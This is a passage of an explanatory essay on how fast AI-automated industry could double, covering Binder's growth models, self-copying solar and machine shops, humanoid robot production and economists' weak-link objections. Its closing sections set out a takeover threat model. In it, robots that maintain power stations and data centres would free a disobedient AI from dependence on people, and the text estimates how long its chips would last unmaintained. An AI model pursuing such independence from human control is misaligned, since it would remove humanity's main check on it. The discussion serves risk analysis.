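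He suspects that competition would keep investment high. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first would produce about twice as much as the second. This gives rival governments a good reason to invest heavily, but it doesn't show that they would. Demand need not run out quickly, since by Binder's estimate, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

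### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The United States has plenty of houses, shops and offices but too few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the shift to the best mix year by year, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption from falling below its present level.

He measures progress mainly by energy production, since every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. The output of machinery and metals can double within months, because current production is small compared with what rapid growth would require. If there are no construction delays, factories run at emergency utilisation and all spare output is invested, energy production takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years for the third doubling.

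With more realistic assumptions, doubling takes longer. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to start work, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it saves 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. So the estimate of one doubling a year applies only after the first few years of full automation.

Binder also has a simpler model, in which investors build a separate automated sector from scratch. If they put in an amount *s* each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes, its capital after *t* years is

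K = (s ÷ g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Total output doubles in about five years if *s* is 13% of national output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if *s* is 0.1%. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment.

These timetables are still optimistic in one respect, because Binder's year-by-year model assumes a planner who knows which industries will be short of capacity and invests accordingly. Real investors would sometimes build the wrong factories. Binder also assumes that robots can do every job from the start, though he points out that the economy may have shifted towards robots and machinery before robots reach that point, which would save time.

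### Production methods designed for robots

Today's factories suit an economy in which labour is expensive and machines have to last. Binder next asked how much faster industry could grow if it changed its methods without inventing anything new. He considers four changes:

- **No human workers on site.** Companies would no longer need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs.
- **Better management.** Every plant would move closer to the performance of the best ones.
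- **Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold in 30 years, so it makes little sense to pay extra for a machine that lasts that long.
- **More labour and less machinery.** Robots and computers would replace a worker at about 8% of the present wage, so factories could use more labour to save on other equipment.

Allowing for construction delays, the first change alone gives a rate of 0.88 a year. All four together give 1.28 to 1.41.

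Binder also looked at older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less machinery per ton. Measured this way, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free. For each of 97 products similar enough to compare, he had a computer choose the cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this brought the rate to 1.69 to 1.84.

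Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings from removing offices are the most convincing part, because it is fairly clear which buildings exist only for people. The savings from short-lived equipment are much less certain. For the upper estimates, he asked the AI model Claude to judge how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and had no measurements to check the answers against. He also didn't recalculate the effects of worse ores for the new methods.

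### Solar power that doubles in weeks

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder allows for better technology and focuses on energy. A power system can't reproduce faster than it generates the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days, and the growth rate can't exceed one tenth per day.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system that lasts one year. Its panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground, and batteries made of iron ore would store power for the night. With 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to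 generate the energy used to build it.

The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to earn it back. Binder accounts for this with a payback time that rises with the growth rate:

payback time = T + gC

T is the payback time if factories were free, and C measures the energy needed to build them. Since g can't exceed one divided by the payback time, its maximum satisfies

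Cg² + Tg = 1

For the system with storage and long power lines, T is 10.4 days and C is 154 days², so the growth rate g is 0.054 per day and the doubling time is 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across the four versions of the design, it ranges from 9 to 23 days.

This is a limit on one part of the economy, not a forecast for all of it. Binder thinks that mining and smelting could probably keep up, but that vehicles, robots and chips might be harder to scale because their supply chains are longer. Some of the technology is also unproven. Engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and the solar cells use perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale.

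At this speed, materials would soon run short. By Binder's figures, a 100-terawatt system would need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and growing from there to 100 takes only two and a half doublings, or about 40 days. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and redesigning the cells to avoid caesium, but either would take time.

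Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies of what an economy with abundant AI labour could build, and cites Binder's as the only public example its authors could think of. Nobody has done a comparable study of robots or chips, the products that worry Binder most, so no similar limit is known for them.

### A machine shop that copies itself in five weeks

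In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposed the "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kg. It contains a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other tools at a fifth of their normal size, along with a two-armed robot 30 cm tall. AI in a distant data centre runs the shop and asks a person for help when it gets stuck.

Feynman estimated the copying time from the price of machine tools. Steel is cheap, so he treated the rest of the price as labour and concluded that one machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. A professional machinist he consulted agreed. He then made three adjustments:

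- Machines a fifth as large finish five times sooner, by the same scaling argument as Drexler's.
- The robot never rests, so it works four times as many hours.
- It is clumsier than a person, so each job takes twice as long.

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Feynman concedes that motors and ovens don't shrink as well as other machines. The estimate also leaves out the time the AI needs to diagnose a failed part or wait for advice, which smaller tools don't reduce.

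The Autofac gets a much easier feedstock than Binder's economy. It starts with a 60-kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, plus three kilowatts of electricity. By weight, the package is 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. Feynman wants later Autofacs to build windmills and a steel mill, after which people would supply only a "starter pack" of non-steel parts weighing about a kilogram. That is enough to cover the 2%, but the lubricant and cutting fluid would add another 3.6 kg.

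He imagines placing the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Doubling every five weeks, the Autofacs would number about a thousand after a year and a billion after three. In the last five weeks, people would have to deliver half a billion starter packs, or about 14 million a day, each with the electronics for a complete automated workshop.

One reader replied that Feynman had underestimated the effort behind the starter pack, and suggested measuring it by value or labour instead of weight. Feynman agreed that these vitamin parts are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. The reader thought people could have built an Autofac decades ago, with outside electronics and a human controlling the robot remotely, but that it couldn't compete with ordinary factories.

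## Today's robot factories and the objections to rapid doubling

Robots have helped to build robots for more than 40 years. NASA's 1980 study mentioned a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open near Mount Fuji, where robots would load the machine tools that cut parts for more robots. The machining could continue overnight with almost nobody there, while people assembled the robots by day. About 100 employees made roughly 100 robots a month.

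Fanuc later automated much of the assembly as well. In the early 2000s, a company vice-president said that its robots were building about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc made its millionth robot in 2023. It produces its own motors and controllers, but it buys chips and many precision gears from other companies and still employs thousands of people. Its history is good evidence that robots can do much of the work of making robots, but weak evidence of how fast they could multiply, because Fanuc makes only as many as it can sell.

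### Robots in use and robots on sale

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. To double the total in one year, manufacturers would have to make more than eight times as many robots as factories installed in 2025. The federation expects annual installations to grow much more slowly, to 806,000 in 2029.

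Sales of humanoid robots are growing far faster, from a much lower base. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a fourth count of nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier, which means sales were doubling about every five months. Counterpoint, the research firm that counted more than 22,000, found that companies shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

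As with 3D printers, ordinary factories can achieve this kind of growth without any self-copying. But several companies now advertise plants where robots make robots. The Chinese company UBTech opened one in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year and that one comes off the line every ten minutes. For now, the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*.

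The plant still seems to run only during human working hours, judging by its own figures. At ten minutes each, making 10,000 robots a year takes 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. If the plant ran nonstop at that rate, it would make more than 52,000 a year.

Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) credits another Chinese company, XPeng, with the first such factory, some 45 years after Fanuc's. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, describes a European plant run by Agile Robots. Even if robots did all the assembly in such plants, somebody would still have to supply the motors, gears and chips.

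### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has the largest announced plans for humanoids. It stopped making two of its car models in May 2026 and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to build its robot, Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Tesla moved workers and engineers from its cars to the robot programme. A company photograph in *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año* (Parolari, 2026) shows a technician assembling a robot hand.

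Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Parolari calls the robots from the new line the first commercial ones, but Lambert reports that Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version, because the one it sells must meet stricter durability standards.

In October, Musk told investors that most of a line for a million robots a year was in place. He expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, as Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports. Tesla's written update gave no production target at all, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Musk now expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says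 hands still a problem* (2026) lists the problems that Musk and one of Tesla's engineers described:

- The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and unlike skin they can't heal.
- Tesla's custom gears may not be reliable enough.
- The AI still has problems with its basic design.

Musk also said the robot mustn't wear out after a month of use. A robot's lifespan affects the number in use as much as the production rate does. At the planned 20,000 a week, the number in use would level off at about 87,000 if each robot lasted a month, and at more than 10 million if each lasted ten years.

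In February 2026, Musk predicted that Optimus would become the first von Neumann machine, a machine that copies itself, and that it could build a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*. So far, people and other machines assemble Optimus from parts, including its chips, and Tesla hasn't settled on a design for its hands. A much better version could operate the machines in a self-copying industry, as people do today. But that industry would also need mines, refineries, machine tools and a chip plant, and somebody would have to send those, or the means to build them, to another planet. Musk's forecast is therefore about a whole industry, and the robots Tesla makes today provide almost no evidence for it.

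### When people still do some of the work

Binder's estimate that industry could double in about a year assumes full automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which people still do some of the work. In their model, production consists of tasks that are all essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper. Machines improve faster than people do, so the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that limit total output.

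How tight this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, it can't do so at all, just as extra engines can't make up for a car's missing wheels. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential. Suppose that machines could suddenly do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would then be multiplied by

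(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, as Jones and Tonetti assumed in January, unlimited software would raise output by only 2%. Unlimited cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 50%. In a March revision, they lowered σ to 0.3, which cuts the gain from unlimited cognitive work to less than 20%.

They also simulated future output, letting automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If automation follows its historical pattern, output in the January version is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with steady growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%.

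The March version also has a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being useful at that point. By May, the growth rate for 2040 in this scenario had risen to 13%, according to Jones's talk slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts at least 30% in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

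All these results depend on how much of the economy machines have already automated, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT, whose answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers may change.

The slower scenario probably underestimates how quickly AI will take over cognitive work. In the January data, machines took over about 3% of the remaining human tasks in software each year, but Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have already mostly stopped writing their own code. The historical pace is more plausible for physical work, given Tesla's difficulties.

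### One task in twenty

Binder replies that a few tasks that still need people would delay rapid growth less than economists expect. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can switch to it. Production could then grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

This seems to conflict with the formula above. If machines did an unlimited amount of 95% of the work and σ were 0.3, output would rise by a factor of only

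20^(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 3.6

But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same amount of work on the remaining tasks. If everybody moved to them, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and output could rise by up to another factor of 20. So Binder is right that moving workers makes a large difference.

The effect of moving freed workers to the remaining tasks depends on what "one task in 20" means. Binder starts with the work people do now, so automating 19 tasks out of 20 frees 95% of workers. Jones and Tonetti count all tasks, including those machines already do. If machines do 81% of tasks today and will eventually do 95%, the human share falls from 19% to 5%. Each remaining task would then get only about four times as many people.

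The workers also have to be able to do the remaining job. Many people could learn to carry boxes or clean a workshop within weeks, but if the missing skill were adjusting a lithography machine, millions of former office workers wouldn't help much for years. A factor of 20 is only 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the last task before it began to limit growth. Binder thinks they would probably manage this, but he has no data on how long the hardest tasks take to automate.

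The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy. Their examples of jobs that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with building factories. Binder measures physical output, which could double even if every nurse and teacher were still human. National income could then grow modestly while the output of machinery grew very rapidly.

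*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the gap between the two camps largely to their views of weak links. But the camps agree on more than their headline numbers imply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, and Binder accepts that missing tasks could slow the build-up. The two camps disagree mostly about how soon the last important tasks will be automated, which we cannot determine from input-output tables or data on past automation.

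### Starting with too few machines

Even if AI could do every job tomorrow, it would have very few robots to use. Binder expects investors to compete for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing during the boom. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

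Humanoid sales provide a rough check on that last figure. Companies shipped about 38,000 humanoids in nine months of 2026, a rate of about 50,000 a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take 7.6 doublings, or a little over three years at the recent pace of one doubling every five months. So the schedule isn't absurd, but few industries keep growing that fast once they are large, and the robots would also have to be much more capable than today's.

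Forethought likewise expects robots to multiply more slowly than AI software. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. The last doubling of the world's robots took about six years.

Chips could be a more serious shortage. Every robot needs some, and the data centres that run its AI need many more. Binder's argument that robots and computing are only a small share of output is a good answer to high chip prices but a poor one to a limit on how fast chips can be made, because paying ten times as much for lithography machines doesn't produce ten times as many that year. ASML's planned 30% increase in capacity for 2027 falls well short of doubling.

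How much this matters depends on how much computing a robot's mind requires. By Binder's main figures, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers and a robot replaces four, so ten million robots would need

10,000,000 × 4 ÷ 130 × 8 ≈ 2.5 million chips

If matching a human brain took 100 times as much computing, they would need 250 million. Both numbers are plausible estimates. At the low end, chip supply might not limit the first few doublings, but at the high end it could limit growth from the start.

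Companies also take time to adopt new technology. Binder considers this delay minor because a few years are small compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because employers can use them much as they use skilled people. This answers the claim that slow adoption would prevent rapid growth altogether, but a few years still matter a great deal to governments trying to prepare for it.

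### Teaching robots physical work

Physical work has no equivalent of the enormous supply of text from which AI systems learned to write. Forethought notes that recording how people do physical tasks is expensive, and that these tasks are more varied than those in AI research. Tesla collects data from its cars as customers drive them, but it has no such fleet of robots. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy, according to Lambert.

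If 10,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would record about 58 million hours a year. The value of that experience depends on how varied the tasks are and whether the robots can tell when they have succeeded. A robot could spend thousands of hours sorting the same parts and learn little about repairing a pump. The plan also requires Tesla to build thousands of robots before they can do much useful work, and to replace any hands that break.

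Binder thinks physical skills will follow once AI can do all remote cognitive work. That work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. He also argues that hardware isn't holding robots back. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. AI systems trained on recordings of people controlling robots have already learned to fold laundry and assemble boxes with simple grippers.

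Remote control is strong evidence that a machine with a capable enough controller can do skilled work. But it doesn't show that the machine will be cheap or durable, which are the problems Musk describes. Surgeons and nuclear engineers can afford equipment and maintenance that would be too expensive for an ordinary factory.

Binder's best reply is that robots don't need human hands. People with prosthetic hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, have worked as farmers and welders. A factory designed for machines could also attach tools directly to robot arms so that robots don't have to grip them. This would avoid many of Tesla's difficulties, but companies would have to redesign their production processes. Existing factories would still need robots that can work in places built for people.

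### Regulation and competition between states

Governments could also try to prevent rapid growth by limiting the number of robots, denying permits for mines and power stations, or requiring people to stay in certain jobs. Binder agrees that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the same machines, and there would always be a temptation to cheat.

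Competition makes a lasting ban difficult. But Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere" fits poorly with how chips are made. As long as a single company supplies the most advanced lithography machines, the governments with power over its exports can slow everyone who needs those machines. The US government has already used export controls on AI itself when, as Binder mentions, it temporarily restricted a new Anthropic model within days of its release. The shortages that could slow the start of rapid growth would also give governments their best opportunity to control that growth. The opportunity would shrink as more countries learned to make the equipment or found ways to manage with simpler chips.

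### Armies and citizens

Binder and Forethought both expect the country that automates first to gain a military advantage. Binder points out that a fully automated economy wouldn't need workers to make its weapons, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then become more powerful than a much larger one. He writes that a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

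This is true if both countries start at the same size and double every year. With a lead of *L* years and a doubling time of *T* years, the leader produces 2^(L/T) times as much. A two-year lead therefore makes the leader only twice as productive if production doubles every two years, and 1.4 times as productive if it doubles every four, as energy production might at first. So in the early years, the leader's advantage might be much smaller than Binder's figure. The second country could also save time by copying designs that already work. And a larger industry doesn't guarantee victory, particularly against a country with nuclear weapons.

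The effect inside countries could be just as important. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they have always depended on them as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares people in an automated economy to horses after the engine replaced them. He fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", noting that rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people and often do.

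Oil is an imperfect comparison. Norway had strong institutions before it found a great deal of oil, and it has stayed democratic. This suggests that a country's institutions before automation could matter a lot. But oil states still need soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse orders, and a fully automated state wouldn't have even that check.

Binder doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, the machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Jones says there would be far more wealth to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. Neither point explains why people who had lost their bargaining power would receive a share. They would have a stronger position if they secured legal rights or ownership of the machines while governments and companies still needed their work.

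### AI that can maintain its own hardware

AI systems currently depend on people to run the power stations, replace failed servers and make new chips. An AI system that got rid of people would soon lose the machines it runs on. This dependence gives people some protection even from a system whose goals they have failed to control. Ellery's lunar machines have a similar limit, since they couldn't multiply without salt from Earth.

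Full automation would remove this protection. Forethought warns that faster industrial growth could allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure. Robots that can build and repair power stations, data centres and other robots for their owners could do the same for an AI system that had stopped obeying those owners. This risk depends less on how quickly industry doubles than on whether it can keep running without people.

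An AI system could reach that point well before it could copy the whole of industry. Suppose 5% of the chips in a data centre fail each year and nobody replaces them. Half would still work after more than 13 years, and spare chips would extend that time. The system would need electricity, cooling and robots to make repairs, but it wouldn't need its own chip plant until much later. Maintaining the robots would be more urgent than replacing the chips. If the robots' hands lasted only a month, they would spend much of their time repairing one another and need a steady supply of new parts.

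Jones, who expects much slower growth than Binder does, also takes the danger seriously. The paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring harm sooner, because a factory needs all its essential parts to work and an attacker only has to break one. For example, someone could use AI that is very good at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before robots could run an economy. In his slides, Jones also asks how people could keep power over something more capable than themselves.

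Jones estimates how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. US policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of national income. Jones acknowledges that the calculation ignores how effective safety measures are and assumes the spending would remove the risk, but he thinks that spending a third of one per cent of US national income on safety, about $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify.
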